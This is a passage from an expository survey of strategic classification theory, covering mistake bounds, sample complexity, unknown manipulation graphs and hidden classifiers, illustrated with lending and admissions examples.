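The number k counts an agent's alternatives but doesn't measure how much harder they make learning. For a lender choosing among 100 thresholds, with applicants who can add up to 10 points, the bound is 12 ln 100, or about 55 mistakes, but ordinary halving makes at most six. Any threshold that accepts some score within an applicant's reach also accepts the highest score they can reach, so the vote on that score decides whether the applicant is accepted. If the lender wrongly rejects an applicant, more than half of the thresholds lie above that score, and the lender can discard them all. On the star, the classifiers disagree about which alternative to accept, so the votes to accept are split among so many points that none gets a majority.

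Ahmadi and colleagues found the same looseness in dense graphs. If an agent at any point can present any other, every classifier admits either everybody or nobody. A learner that accepts everyone until its first mistake, and no one after that, makes at most one mistake, although k is as large as it can be. For other graphs, they start the biased vote in the same way. The learner accepts everyone until an unqualified agent gets in, then discards every candidate classifier that accepts anything this agent could have presented. In a dense graph, that removes a large part of the class.

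When there are few feature vectors, a simpler method can beat the biased vote's guarantee. In *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, Ahmadi and colleagues describe a learner that starts by accepting every point. Whenever it accepts an unqualified agent, it rejects the point that agent presented in all later rounds. If a perfect classifier exists, the learner never rejects a point which that classifier accepts, so it never turns away a qualified agent. It therefore makes at most one mistake per feature vector. With 100 feature vectors, k = 10 and a class that contains every possible classifier, this bound is 100 mistakes, while the biased vote's bound of (k+2) ln|H| is about 832.

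### No deterministic learner can do without k

Some dependence on k is unavoidable, at least for deterministic learners. The proof of Ahmadi and colleagues uses the star again. The adversary looks at the rule the learner has published and picks an agent accordingly:

- If the rule accepts the centre, it sends an unqualified agent from any leaf j. The agent gets in. Among the k classifiers, only hⱼ would also have been wrong.
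- If the rule rejects the centre but accepts some leaf j, it sends an unqualified agent from leaf j. The agent gets in, and again only hⱼ would have been wrong.
- If the rule rejects everything, it sends a qualified agent from the centre. The agent stays out, and all k classifiers would have been right.

The learner errs in every round, whatever classifier it publishes, but at most one of the k classifiers in the class would err in any given round. After k−1 rounds, at least one classifier would therefore have made no mistakes. The adversary then sends only qualified agents from that classifier's leaf, so the whole sequence is realizable, and the learner has made at least k−1 mistakes. On a star with 1,000 leaves, the learner makes at least 999 mistakes, while halving without manipulation would make at most nine with a class of the same size.

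The learner would make the same k−1 mistakes even if it found out each agent's true features at the end of the round, because it must publish its rule before the agent arrives, and the adversary exploits that rule. Hidden features do, however, explain why voting with induced classifiers gets stuck forever.

The adversary must know the rule before it picks the agent. It can always work out a deterministic learner's rule by running the same algorithm. The construction can fail against a learner that chooses its rule at random, but Hutton and colleagues later found another that also works against randomized learners in long runs.

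The 2023 paper leaves a gap of roughly a factor of ln|H| between its lower bound of k−1 and its upper bound of (k+2) ln|H|. A year later, Cohen and colleagues closed the gap up to a factor of log k, using the Littlestone dimension in place of ln|H|.

### When no classifier is perfect

In the agnostic case the learner has to lower the weight of candidates that err instead of discarding them. Without manipulation, the usual deterministic method is the weighted majority algorithm, which starts every candidate with weight 1, follows the weighted vote, and halves the weight of each candidate that errs. In the lecture slides *Online learning*, Blum (2025) gives a bound of 2.4 (OPT + log₂|H|) mistakes. Blum adds that this is not so good if the best candidate is wrong 20% of the time, since the learner may then be wrong 48% of the time.

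Ahmadi and colleagues combine this with the biased vote. The learner accepts a point if the candidates that accept it hold at least a fraction 1/(k+2) of the total weight. After a mistake, it takes the candidates that the biased vote would have discarded and divides their weights by e (about 2.72). It may miss some candidates that would have erred on that agent. If an unqualified agent gets in by presenting v, for example, the learner penalizes the candidates that accept v, but not those that reject v and accept something else the agent could have presented. But every candidate it penalizes would have erred, so the best candidate loses weight in at most OPT rounds, and its final weight is at least e^(−OPT).

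The total weight starts at |H|, and each mistake shrinks it by a factor of at most 1 − 1/(e(k+2)). Since the total can't fall below the weight of the best candidate,

e^(−OPT) ≤ |H| · (1 − 1/(e(k+2)))^M, and therefore M ≤ e(k+2)(ln|H| + OPT).

The constant e is a little larger than necessary. The proof counts a penalty as removing only 1/e of a candidate's weight, about 37%, but dividing by e removes about 63%. Using 63% would lower the constant from about 2.7 to about 1.6. The factor k+2 in front of OPT matters far more, and no deterministic learner can avoid a factor of that order.

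To prove this, Ahmadi and colleagues keep the star adversary going for all T rounds. The learner errs in every round, but at most one of the k classifiers does, so together they make at most T errors and one of them makes at most T/k. Hence OPT ≤ T/k, and the learner makes at least k · OPT mistakes. With k = 10, the learner is wrong about every agent while some fixed classifier is wrong about at most one in ten, so the Stackelberg regret is at least 0.9T.

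The star example has a classical parallel in choosing among N actions. Hoefer (2019) states in *Learning and Correlated Equilibria* that an adversary can make any deterministic learner lose in every round, while the best action loses in at most one round out of N. Ordinary yes-or-no prediction avoids this because there are only two possible answers, so when a learner follows the weighted majority and is wrong, at least half the candidates by weight are also wrong. On the star, the learner can be wrong while all but one of the k classifiers are right, as if it were choosing among k actions instead of two answers.

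### What a factor of k does over a long run

Measured per round, an additive gap shrinks over time, unlike a multiplicative one. The table gives the guaranteed maximum number of mistakes for 1,000 candidates, the best of which errs on 1% of agents. The two middle columns are for learners that face no manipulation. The randomized one picks each candidate with probability proportional to its weight, which gives the bound OPT + √((T/2) ln|H|).

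| Agents | Best candidate | Weighted majority | Randomized learner | Biased weighted vote, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 48 | 69 | 552 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 264 | 286 | 3,487 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 2,424 | 1,588 | 32,845 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 24,024 | 11,858 | 326,419 |

After a million agents, the randomized learner has misclassified at most 1.2% of them, close to the best candidate's 1%. The guarantee for the biased weighted vote has levelled off at 33%. If the best candidate misclassifies more than about 3% of agents, that guarantee allows a mistake in every round.

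These are upper bounds, and a real lender might do much better, since its applicants are not chosen to cause mistakes. But the lower bound shows that no deterministic algorithm can match the best classifier in the worst case. For k = 10, an adversary can run the star construction for a tenth of the rounds and then send only agents on whom the best classifier is right. That classifier errs on at most 1% of all agents, and the learner on at least 10%. When the best error rate is 1%, the error rate that a deterministic learner can guarantee in a long run is therefore between 10% and 33%.

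### A graph with false edges

All of this assumes that the learner knows exactly which manipulations agents can make. Ahmadi and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the learner's graph include false edges, which represent manipulations that agents can't make, as long as it contains every true edge.

Wrong admissions cause no difficulty, because an agent that presented v was able to do so. Rejecting a qualified agent can cause a problem. According to the learner's graph, the agent may have had an alternative that the published rule accepts. If many candidates also accept that alternative, few or none reject all of the agent's options. The learner would then have almost no candidates to penalize, and could repeat the mistake.

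But the agent's failure to get in is itself informative. An agent who could have moved to an accepted point would have done so, and therefore any edge from this agent to an accepted point must be false. The modified algorithm strikes these points off the agent's list and penalizes the candidates that reject everything left on it. The list still includes all the agent's real options, so each penalized candidate would indeed have erred. The learner also rejected every point on the list, so the counting argument works as before. The bound is

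e(k̂+2)(ln|H| + OPT),

where k̂ is the largest number of alternatives in the learner's graph, and OPT is still the number of errors the best candidate makes when agents follow the true graph. If a lender thinks that applicants can add 12 points when they can really add 10, its bound for 1,000 candidates in the realizable case rises from 225 mistakes to 263.

Underestimating how much agents can manipulate is more dangerous. Suppose that applicants can add 12 points to their scores, that those with a true score of 60 or more are qualified, and that the lender believes applicants can add only 10. The perfect threshold is 72. If the lender publishes 75, an applicant at 60 can't reach it and is wrongly rejected. The lender calculates that this applicant could have presented at most 70, so it penalizes every threshold above 70, including the perfect one. The realizable version of the algorithm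 would discard the perfect threshold permanently.

A learner can use this asymmetry when agents differ in how far they can move in the graph. Ahmadi and colleagues consider two groups, one able to take a single step and the other two. Each agent's group is random, and the learner finds out which it is only after publishing its rule. The learner could treat everyone as able to take two steps, which adds false edges for the single-step group. An agent can have up to k² alternatives within two steps, so the mistake bound multiplies OPT by a factor of order k² + 2. If a share β of agents can take only one step, a version that penalizes candidates differently for each group lowers this to k + 1 + 1/β whenever that is smaller. For k = 10, the factor is 13 if half the agents can take only one step, but it stays at 102 if only one in a hundred is limited to one step.

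## 2024: the same class and graph in both settings

Online mistakes can grow in proportion to k on the star graph, and the induced class in the offline examples can be much more complex than the original one. Cohen and colleagues measure both effects for the same class H and the same known graph. Manipulation multiplies the number of samples an offline learner needs by at most about log k. It multiplies the number of online mistakes by about log k if the learner sees each agent's true features before publishing a classifier, and by about k if the learner must publish first.

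### What the learner sees

Cohen and colleagues use the same protocol of T rounds for both settings, but they vary what the learner knows when it publishes.

Some learners see an agent's true features before they publish a classifier. A college may already have an applicant's grades from an earlier year, and a teacher who sets a take-home exam that students might complete with ChatGPT already knows their abilities from class. Other learners must publish first, and afterwards they see either the true features or only the features the agent presented. For example, Cohen and colleagues point out that colleges that require applicants to submit all their SAT scores learn about the first attempt as well as the best one.

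### Offline, the cost is a factor of log k

Offline learning depends on the VC dimension of the induced class H̃, so the task is to bound this dimension in terms of k and d_V, the VC dimension of H.

Suppose H̃ shatters n feature vectors. The outcome for an agent depends only on how the classifier labels the agent's own features and its k or fewer alternatives. The outcomes for all n agents therefore depend on the labels of at most n(k+1) points. Sauer's lemma, which Filmus and colleagues restate, limits the number of ways in which H can label m points to (em/d_V)^d_V, where e is about 2.718 and m is at least d_V. Since H̃ produces all 2ⁿ patterns of outcomes,

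2ⁿ ≤ (e · n(k+1)/d_V)^d_V.

Taking logarithms gives

n ≤ d_V · log₂(e(k+1) · n/d_V).

The left side grows faster than the right, so the inequality bounds n. Cohen and colleagues use a coarser count, of order (nk)^d_V, which bounds the VC dimension of H̃ by order d_V log(k·d_V). The finer count improves this to order d_V log k. With k = 1,024 and d_V = 5, the inequality fails once n reaches 77, so the dimension is at most 76.

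Cohen and colleagues also construct a class whose dimension grows by a factor of log₂ k. For k = 4, the construction has two starting points, A and B. An agent at A can present A1, A2, A3 or A4, and an agent at B can present B1, B2, B3 or B4. H contains four classifiers.

| Classifier | Points it accepts | Agents at A | Agents at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | none | out | out |
| h₂ | B2 | out | in |
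| h₃ | A3 | in | out |
| h₄ | A4 and B4 | in | in |

The last two columns contain all four patterns, so H̃ shatters the pair A and B. Its VC dimension is 2, since shattering three points would take eight classifiers. H has VC dimension 1, because shattering two points would take one classifier that accepts both and others that accept only one of them. The only two points that any classifier accepts together are A4 and B4, and no classifier accepts just one of those.

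For larger k, the construction has log₂ k starting points with k alternatives each, and one classifier for each of the k patterns. To raise the VC dimension of H to d_V, Cohen and colleagues take d_V separate copies and include one classifier for every combination of patterns across the copies. The induced class then has VC dimension d_V log₂ k.

The product d_V log₂ k is 50 when k = 1,024 and d_V = 5. Ignoring constants, a learner in the realizable case with ε = δ = 0.05 needs about 160 samples without manipulation. With manipulation, it needs between 1,060 and 1,580 for the worst class and graph.

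### Finite classes do not need k

If H is finite, the learner has a guarantee that does not mention k. Each classifier induces exactly one labelling of true features, so H̃ has at most as many members as H. In the realizable case, as in ordinary learning, a candidate with a strategic loss above ε survives m samples with probability at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such candidate survives is at most |H| times as large, and it falls below δ when

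m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

For 1,000 classifiers and ε = δ = 0.05, about 198 samples are enough, whether agents have one alternative or a million.

This agrees with the lower bound of d_V log₂ k, because the class used to prove that bound is large. An induced class of dimension log₂ k needs at least k classifiers, so ln|H| in the finite-class bound is at least ln k.

### True features are free offline

To compute each candidate classifier's strategic loss on the sample, the offline learner needs the agents' true features and their alternatives. It can get them even if it sees only what agents present. Errors do not count during training, so it can accept everyone or reject everyone, and agents then present their true features because they gain nothing by moving. The sample bounds are therefore the same whether the learner sees true features first, sees them later or has to infer them in this way.

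Accepting everyone reveals agents' true features only if agents who are already accepted do not move. Ahmadi and colleagues do not assume this in *Strategic Littlestone Dimension*, where an accepted agent may present any other accepted point within reach. Rejecting everyone still reveals true features, because in their model an agent that cannot be accepted does not move.

### Online, with true features first

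The four-classifier example also works against an online learner that knows exactly where each agent starts. The adversary sends an agent from A, waits for the decision and declares it wrong. Two of the four classifiers agree with the declared label, whichever it is. The adversary then does the same with an agent from B, and one classifier still fits both labels. The learner has now made two mistakes, but without manipulation it could learn this class with one. In general, the adversary can force d_L log₂ k mistakes, where d_L is the Littlestone dimension of H. Randomizing helps the learner only a little, as it does without manipulation.

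To show that a learner can come close to this, Cohen and colleagues convert an ordinary online learner into a strategic one. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most d_L mistakes if it receives correct labels for individual points. Strategic feedback is less precise, because a qualified agent's label shows only that the perfect classifier accepts at least one of the agent's options, not which one.

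The solution is to try every option. The learner keeps a weighted collection of copies of the Standard Optimal Algorithm, called experts, and starts with a single expert of weight 1. When an agent with true features x arrives, each expert votes yes if it would accept x or any of the agent's alternatives. If the yes votes hold at least half of the total weight, the learner publishes a classifier that accepts only x. Otherwise it rejects everything. It changes the collection only after a mistake:

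- After a wrong acceptance, each expert that voted yes receives the label "no" for an option it would have accepted, and loses half its weight.
- After a wrong rejection, the learner splits each expert that voted no into as many copies as the agent has options, at most k+1. Each copy receives the label "yes" for a different option. Together the copies get half of the old expert's weight, in equal shares.

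Either kind of mistake halves the weight of experts that held at least half of the total, so the total falls by at least a quarter. Meanwhile, there is always one expert that has received only correct labels, because one copy in every split gets the right option. This expert receives a label only when it has itself made a mistake, which happens at most d_L times. Each label divides its weight by at most 2(k+1). After N mistakes by the learner,

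(3/4)^N ≥ (1/(2(k+1)))^d_L, and therefore N ≤ 4·d_L·ln(2(k+1)).

For k = 1,024 and d_L = 5, the learner makes at most 152 mistakes, and an adversary can force 50 in the worst case. The logarithm arises because each split may leave the correct expert with only a small share of the weight.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not the computing time. Each wrong rejection can multiply the number of experts by 1,025, so after three wrong rejections the learner might have to track about a billion experts.

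Cohen and colleagues use a standard method to extend the result to the case in which no classifier is perfect. They start with a learner that makes at most M mistakes in the realizable case. For every set of at most M rounds, they create an expert that follows this learner but reverses its decisions in those rounds. One of these experts makes the same decisions as the best classifier in H. There are roughly T^M experts, so a learner that picks among them at random according to their weights has regret of order √(M·T·log T).

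Cohen and colleagues state the regret as order √(k log k · d_L · T log T). The learner described above makes M only of order d_L log k, so the factor k inside the root is unnecessary. Cohen and colleagues do not know how to apply the method if the learner must publish first, because the method cannot reverse a decision without knowing which agent it concerns.

### Online, with the classifier published first

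A learner that must publish its classifier before seeing the agent needs one that works for whoever arrives. Cohen and colleagues keep the experts but change the voting rule, as the 2023 biased majority vote did. The learner accepts a point if the experts that accept it hold at least 1/(2(k+1)) of the total weight.

If the learner rejects a qualified agent, the same counting argument as for the biased majority vote shows that experts who together hold at least half the total weight rejected all of the agent's options. The learner splits these experts as before, which reduces the total weight by at least a quarter.

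A wrong acceptance removes much less weight. If an unqualified agent gets in by presenting v, the learner can be sure only that v is a wrong answer, and the experts that accept v may hold as little as 1/(2(k+1)) of the weight. Halving their weight lowers the total by only 1/(4(k+1)), so the same calculation now gives

N ≤ 4(k+1)·d_L·ln(2(k+1)).

For k = 1,024 and d_L = 5, the bound is about 156,000 mistakes. It holds even if the learner sees only the features agents present, because the learner uses only v after a wrong acceptance, and a rejected agent shows its true features anyway.

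On a star with 1,024 leaves, where each classifier accepts a single leaf, the algorithm does far better than this. The first expert rejects everything. Suppose the learner rejects a qualified agent from the centre. It then splits the expert into 1,025 copies, one for each leaf and one for the centre, and deletes the centre's copy because no classifier in the class accepts the centre. Each leaf is now accepted by one expert in 1,024, which is above the threshold of one in 2,050, so the learner accepts every leaf. From then on, each wrong acceptance eliminates the expert for the leaf where it happens, so the learner makes at most 1,024 mistakes in total.

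No deterministic learner can do much better on this graph. An adversary can force k−1 mistakes on one star, and Cohen and colleagues use d_L separate stars to force d_L(k−1). Their printed proof needs a correction in the case where the learner accepts the centre. There, the adversary sends an unqualified agent from the centre, but every classifier in the class would admit that agent. The adversary should instead send an unqualified agent from a leaf, as in the 2023 construction, where agents at leaves can present the centre.

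The upper bound is a factor of order log k above this lower bound. Unlike the 2023 bound of (k+2) ln|H|, it does not depend on the size of the class, so it also applies to infinite classes. For finite classes, the older bound is often lower. With five stars of 1,024 leaves each, the class has 1,024⁵ classifiers and the older bound is about 35,600 mistakes. For k = 1,024 and d_L = 5, the new bound is lower only if the class has more than about 10⁶⁶ classifiers.

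### Why publishing first costs so much

An online learner could also accept everyone in order to see true features. On the star, the adversary would respond by sending an unqualified agent from some leaf. The learner would make a mistake, see which leaf the agent came from, and rule out one of the 1,024 classifiers. It would make another mistake each time it gathered information this way, and the adversary would choose what it learned.

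Offline, the learner collects a sample of this kind without its mistakes being counted, and the agents are drawn from a distribution. The learner may still publish the wrong leaf, but it will be one from which no unqualified agent in the sample came. If there were many unqualified agents at that leaf, the sample would probably have included one, so the mistake affects few people. Online, the adversary can send an agent from that leaf.

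Seeing true features after the round does not help a deterministic learner on the star, but seeing them before the round limits it to one mistake per star. If the agent is at the centre, the learner publishes a classifier that accepts the centre, and no agent from a leaf is present to exploit this. If the agent is at a leaf, the learner rejects everything until it rejects a qualified agent, and that mistake identifies the perfect classifier.

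Learners that choose their classifier at random can accept everyone in a few rounds that the adversary cannot predict, as Hutton and colleagues do with the all-positive classifier.

### Two classes side by side

The table compares the two constructions for k = 1,024. It uses five copies of each, so both classes have VC dimension and Littlestone dimension 5. The pattern class is the larger version of the four-classifier example. The last row gives the upper bounds that hold for every class and graph with these values of k and d.

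| | VC dimension of the induced class (offline) | Mistakes, true features first | Mistakes, classifier published first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either class, no manipulation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pattern class | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Star class | 5 | 5 | 5,115 |
| Upper bound for any class | 76 | 152 | about 156,000 |

The mistake counts are for the best deterministic learner against the worst realizable sequence. Cohen and colleagues prove only the lower bounds for the two classes, but short arguments show that these values are exact.

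For the pattern class, the learner can start by rejecting everything. When it rejects a qualified agent at a starting point, it accepts that point from then on, which is safe because no other agent can present it. Each such mistake reveals one part of the pattern, and rejecting a qualified agent at any other point reveals the whole pattern. The learner therefore makes at most ten mistakes per copy, even though it publishes its classifier first.

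For the star class, the learner can publish one leaf per star and drop it after a mistake there, making at most 1,023 mistakes per star.

Manipulation makes the pattern class harder to learn, and equally so in every setting. It makes the star class harder only when an online learner has to publish its classifier first. If k doubles to 2,048, the three values for the pattern class rise from 50 to 55, while the last value for the star class rises from 5,115 to 10,235.

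### Turning an online learner into an offline one

Without manipulation, a good online learner can be turned into a good offline learner. The standard method is to run it on independent draws and stop when one of its classifiers has made no errors for long enough. Cohen and colleagues do not apply this method to strategic learners, but their bounds show what would happen if they did.

Suppose a learner that publishes first makes at most M mistakes and changes its classifier only after a mistake. It then uses at most M+1 classifiers. One with a strategic loss above ε gets n agents in a row right with probability at most e^(−εn). If the learner stops at the first classifier that gets

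n = ln((M+1)/δ)/ε

agents in a row right, the chance that it stops at a bad one is at most δ. It needs at most (M+1)·n samples.

For the five stars, M is 5,115. With ε = δ = 0.05, n is about 231 and the argument requires about 1.2 million samples. By the finite-class bound, about 753 samples are enough for a learner that picks a classifier with no strategic errors on the sample.

A sharper form of the argument needs only on the order of (M + log(1/δ))/ε samples, but this is still proportional to M. For the hardest classes and graphs, M is at least d_L(k−1) and at most on the order of d_L·k·log k. Direct offline learning needs a number of samples proportional to d_V log k. If d_L = d_V, the conversion needs roughly k/log k to k times as many samples as direct learning.

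The learner that sees each agent's true features before publishing a classifier makes far fewer mistakes, but it may not convert into an offline learner. An offline learner can obtain true features and could run this learner on its sample. However, this learner publishes a different classifier for each agent, and there may be no single classifier that makes the same decisions. On a star, for example, it starts by admitting agents from the centre and rejecting agents from the leaves, which no single published classifier can do.

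## 2023 to 2025: unknown manipulation and hidden classifiers

The bounds in the last two sections assume that the learner knows every move an agent could make and the agent knows the classifier. In practice, a college cannot tell how often an applicant could afford to retake the SAT, and many lenders keep their scoring rules secret.

A learner that does not know the manipulation graph, which specifies the moves available to agents, cannot compute how an unpublished classifier would have performed. This hurts offline learners most, because they rely on testing every candidate on a sample of unmanipulated data. Without the graph, they too have to publish classifiers and observe how agents respond.

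### Agents with different reach

*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) studies agents who can each move to any point within a radius r of their true features. The learner can measure distances but does not know r, and two agents with the same features may have different radii. The hypothesis class H is finite and contains a perfect classifier.

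If the learner sees each agent's true features x before it publishes a classifier, not knowing the manipulation radii doesn't worsen its online mistake bound. An agent with radius r can get h to accept it exactly when the nearest point that h accepts is within r of x. The learner can rank the candidate classifiers by this distance without knowing r, and the Strategic Halving algorithm publishes the one at the median. If that classifier rejects a qualified agent, r must be below the median distance and the perfect classifier's distance must be at most r, so the learner discards every candidate at the median distance or further away. If it accepts an unqualified agent, the learner discards every candidate at the median distance or closer. Each mistake removes at least half the candidates, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, as in ordinary halving.

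Shao and colleagues convert this into an offline learner that needs on the order of log|H| · log log|H| / ε samples for a fixed δ. The conversion has the same difficulty as the one for the 2024 learner that sees true features first, because Strategic Halving may publish a different classifier for each agent. Consider a star with three leaves, where the perfect classifier accepts leaf 3. The learner makes no mistakes if it publishes a classifier that accepts leaf 1 for agents at the centre and one that accepts leaf 2 for unqualified agents at leaf 1. If it published the first classifier for everybody, it would admit the unqualified agents at leaf 1. The argument therefore works only if the learner can keep choosing a classifier for each agent after training. A learner that must use a single classifier can instead rely on a bound of order log²|H|/ε, which comes from an algorithm that sees the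 features only after publishing.

In the online setting, the worst case rises from log₂|H| mistakes to |H| − 1 when the learner sees the features only after choosing a classifier. The star graph forces this many mistakes on deterministic learners even if they know the graph. Shao and colleagues prove the same bound for randomized learners, using an example that depends on the manipulation radii being unknown. Classifier hᵢ accepts only point i, and next to each point i is a starting position from which some agents can reach it and others cannot. The adversary sends unqualified agents from these positions, and each can reach the neighboring point unless the perfect classifier accepts that point. A learner that knew the agents' radii could rule out hᵢ without making a mistake, but one that doesn't know them has to accept point i and see whether the agent reaches it.

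In this example, a randomized learner errs in about one round in |H|, so the adversary needs on the order of |H|² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, to force all the mistakes. In shorter runs, a learner that publishes a random surviving candidate makes at most √(4T ln|H|) mistakes on average in T rounds. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 agents, this bound is about 526.

Offline, a proper learner that sees an agent's features only after publishing its classifier can need on the order of |H|/ε samples. The improper learner behind the log²|H|/ε bound publishes unions of surviving candidates, which accept every point that any of their members accepts. It picks the size of each union at random from the powers of two. Suppose one candidate in 16 would wrongly admit the next agent. A single random candidate would probably reject the agent, and the learner would learn nothing. A union of hundreds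 would admit the agent, but the agent would move to the nearest point the union accepts, so the learner could discard only the few candidates that accept a point at least as near. A union of about 16 is likely to contain one or two of the bad candidates, and the mistake then lets the learner discard a good share of all the bad ones.

The table gives the worst case over all classes of N classifiers, ignoring constants and, in the last two rows, logarithms.

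| What the learner sees | Mistakes online | Samples offline |
|---|---|---|
| True features before publishing | log N | between (log N)/ε and (log N)²/ε |
| True features after publishing | N | the same, but N/ε for proper learners |
| Only the features presented | N | unknown, but N/ε for learners that use only their mistakes |
| No features | N | N/ε |

If the learner knew the radii, the first three rows would have the same offline entry, because the learner could accept everyone and see their true features. When the radii are unknown, accepting everyone is not enough, because an agent with no reason to move reveals its starting point but not how far it can move, and an agent that does move may hide its starting point.

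All the logarithmic bounds depend on ranking candidate classifiers by distance. If each agent can have an arbitrary set of possible manipulations, some classes require about |H| mistakes online and |H|/ε samples offline, up to logarithms, whatever the learner observes. In the proof's example, every agent has the same true features, so observing them doesn't help. The learner can do little better than try the classifiers one by one and discard each after its first mistake.

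### A known family of graphs

Cohen and colleagues give the learner more information. All agents follow one graph, which is unknown to the learner but belongs to a finite family G of graphs with at most k alternatives per agent. The learner sees each agent's true features before it publishes a classifier and the presented features afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues' offline learner publishes a rule that accepts everything except the agent's own features. The agent then moves to one of its alternatives, which they assume it picks at random. After collecting these moves, the learner looks for a graph that contains every observed move and a classifier that makes no errors on the sample if agents follow that graph. Among such pairs, it chooses the one whose graph gives the sampled agents the fewest alternatives.

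For example, a lender might not know whether applicants can add up to 10 points or up to 12. If the true limit is 12, one move in six exceeds 10 points, and the chance that 20 applicants all stay within 10 is less than 3%. If the true limit is 10, no move will ever contradict the 12-point graph, so the lender reaches the right answer by preferring the graph that gives applicants fewer alternatives.

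In general, an agent with an alternative that a candidate graph lacks will reveal it with probability at least 1/k, so the learner needs about k times as many samples to notice. False alternatives are then rare too. The chosen graph has no more alternatives on average than the true one, so it can include many false ones only if it omits as many true ones. Learning without knowing the graph takes on the order of k·log|G|/ε extra samples, or about 1,400 for k = 10, 1,000 graphs and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants.

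Cohen and colleagues also prove that log|G|/ε samples can be too few even when every agent has only one alternative. In this proof, the adversary picks the true graph after seeing the sample, so it has more power than in an ordinary offline lower bound. The proof does not establish whether the factor k is necessary.

The guarantee is much weaker if no graph in the family is exactly right. The learner sees only one move per agent, so it cannot measure how often a graph gets an agent's whole list of alternatives wrong. Instead, it minimises a measurable substitute, which may understate the true error by a factor of k or overstate it by a factor of 3. If the best graph is wrong for 1% of agents and k = 10, the chosen graph could be wrong for 30%, and more data would not improve this guarantee.

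Online, the learner can accept every point that is an alternative for the current agent in fewer than half of the remaining graphs. If an unqualified agent is accepted at such a point, the learner can discard at least half the graphs, so this happens at most log₂|G| times. For the other points, the learner uses the algorithm for a known graph. The total number of mistakes is at most of order d_L·k·log k + log|G|. A family of 1,000 graphs adds only about ten mistakes to the bound for publishing first, and some dependence on |G| is unavoidable for deterministic learners.

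This approach fails if the learner sees the features only after publishing a classifier. Cohen and colleagues prove that with n graphs and n classifiers, an adversary can then force n − 1 mistakes on any deterministic learner, even if no agent has more than two alternatives. With 1,000 of each, that is 999 mistakes, compared with at most 27 for the biased majority vote if the learner knew the graph.

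A variant of the star shows how this can happen. Agents at every leaf can present the centre, but in graph i, agents at the centre can present only leaf i. The perfect classifier accepts only leaf i, and the learner does not know i. The adversary plays as it does on the ordinary star, and each mistake rules out at most one value of i. A learner that saw each agent first would again make at most one mistake.

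### Batches without labels

*Strategic Classification with Unknown User Manipulations* (Lechner, Urner and Ben-David, 2023) models situations like that of a university that changes its admission criteria every year but must wait several years to see whether the students it admitted graduate. The learner starts with one labelled sample of true features and publishes a classifier. In each later round, it receives an unlabelled batch of applications, which applicants have already adapted to the last classifier, and may publish a new classifier.

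Even without labels, a learner can use the batches to estimate how far applicants can move. Suppose 30% of a lender's original sample scored 60 or more, and after the lender publishes a threshold of 60, 42% do. Then 12% of applicants must have raised their scores to qualify. If 12% of the original sample scored between 50 and 59, applicants can probably raise their scores by at most about 10 points.

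Lechner and colleagues prove that this works when the possible graphs are nested, as when everyone can move by the same unknown amount. For thresholds, a constant number of rounds is enough if some threshold has zero loss. Otherwise the learner needs on the order of log(1/ε) rounds of binary search. In both cases the number of samples grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Similar bounds hold for other classes if a VC dimension that combines the graphs and the classifiers is finite.

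These results use the stricter loss of Lechner and Urner, which also penalizes classifiers that give agents a reason to manipulate. Allowing more manipulation never lowers this loss, so a classifier with zero loss when applicants can add 12 points also has zero loss when they can add 10. If a perfect classifier exists, the learner can prepare for the largest graph under which zero loss on the sample is possible. Lechner and colleagues use this idea to build an improper learner that needs no manipulated data and works for every class of finite VC dimension. Under the ordinary strategic loss, overestimating manipulation can cause errors. A threshold of 72 is perfect if qualified applicants start at 60 and can add 12 points, but if they can add only 10, it rejects those at 60 and 61.

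Some institutions cannot experiment in this way. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, study a learner that must commit to one classifier without knowing how people will respond. They point out that in public policy, repeated changes may be infeasible and even one bad round unacceptable.

### When agents have to guess the rule

Applicants still try to satisfy a lender's rule when the lender hides it. In Germany, volunteers gave their data to a project that tried to reconstruct the secret credit score of the agency SCHUFA. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that chooses a classifier as if agents knew it, but keeps it secret. Agents estimate the classifier from examples of its decisions and respond to their estimate. The price of opacity is the firm's error rate in this setting minus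 its error rate when agents know the classifier.

In the offline lender example, a threshold of 70 classifies everyone correctly, because applicants are qualified from 60 and can add up to 10 points. Suppose applicants believe the threshold is 68. Those who can reach 68 stop there, those already at 68 or 69 do nothing, and the lender rejects every qualified applicant who needed to manipulate, from 60 to 69. If they believe it is 72, the lender rejects only the qualified applicants at 60 and 61, who give up because they can't reach 72. Underestimating the threshold by 2 points therefore excludes more qualified applicants than overestimating it by 2.

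An agent who knows the classifier is accepted whenever acceptance is within reach, so secrecy can only turn acceptances into rejections. The price of opacity, which is the increase in error caused by secrecy, is therefore the share of agents who are qualified and lose acceptance minus the share who are unqualified and lose it. If the classifier makes no errors when public, the second share is zero and secrecy cannot reduce error. Ghalme and colleagues show more generally that the price of opacity is positive if the share of agents who lose acceptance is more than twice the classifier's error rate when public.

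Hiding the classifier can reduce error when the public classifier is poor. Suppose a regulator caps the threshold at 65, so a lender that publishes its threshold admits unqualified applicants with scores from 55 to 59. If applicants believe the threshold is 64, the lender rejects everyone from 55 to 64. If 12% of applicants are between 55 and 59 and 8% are between 60 and 64, hiding the rule lowers the error rate from 12% to 8%. Ghalme and colleagues also found a negative price of opacity in one of their simulations, where the population was drawn from two overlapping normal distributions.

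In the main simulation, agents had a single normally distributed feature and half were qualified. When agents saw only a few examples, hiding the classifier raised the firm's error rate by about 50 percentage points, because the firm rejected nearly all the qualified agents. The increase levelled off at about 30 points once agents saw 100 examples. Their estimates of the classifier were very accurate by then, but an estimate only slightly too low can still leave an agent just short of the boundary.

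Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, with the platform's own credit grades as labels, and simulated how applicants would change six of their features. Hiding the rule raised the lender's error by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. With few examples, the lender rejected about half of the qualified applicants whom it would have accepted if they had known the rule. When applicants learned from their friends' results, those with few connections suffered most. One simulated user would have received a loan without changing any features, but misjudged the rule from friends' rejections, changed the features and was rejected.

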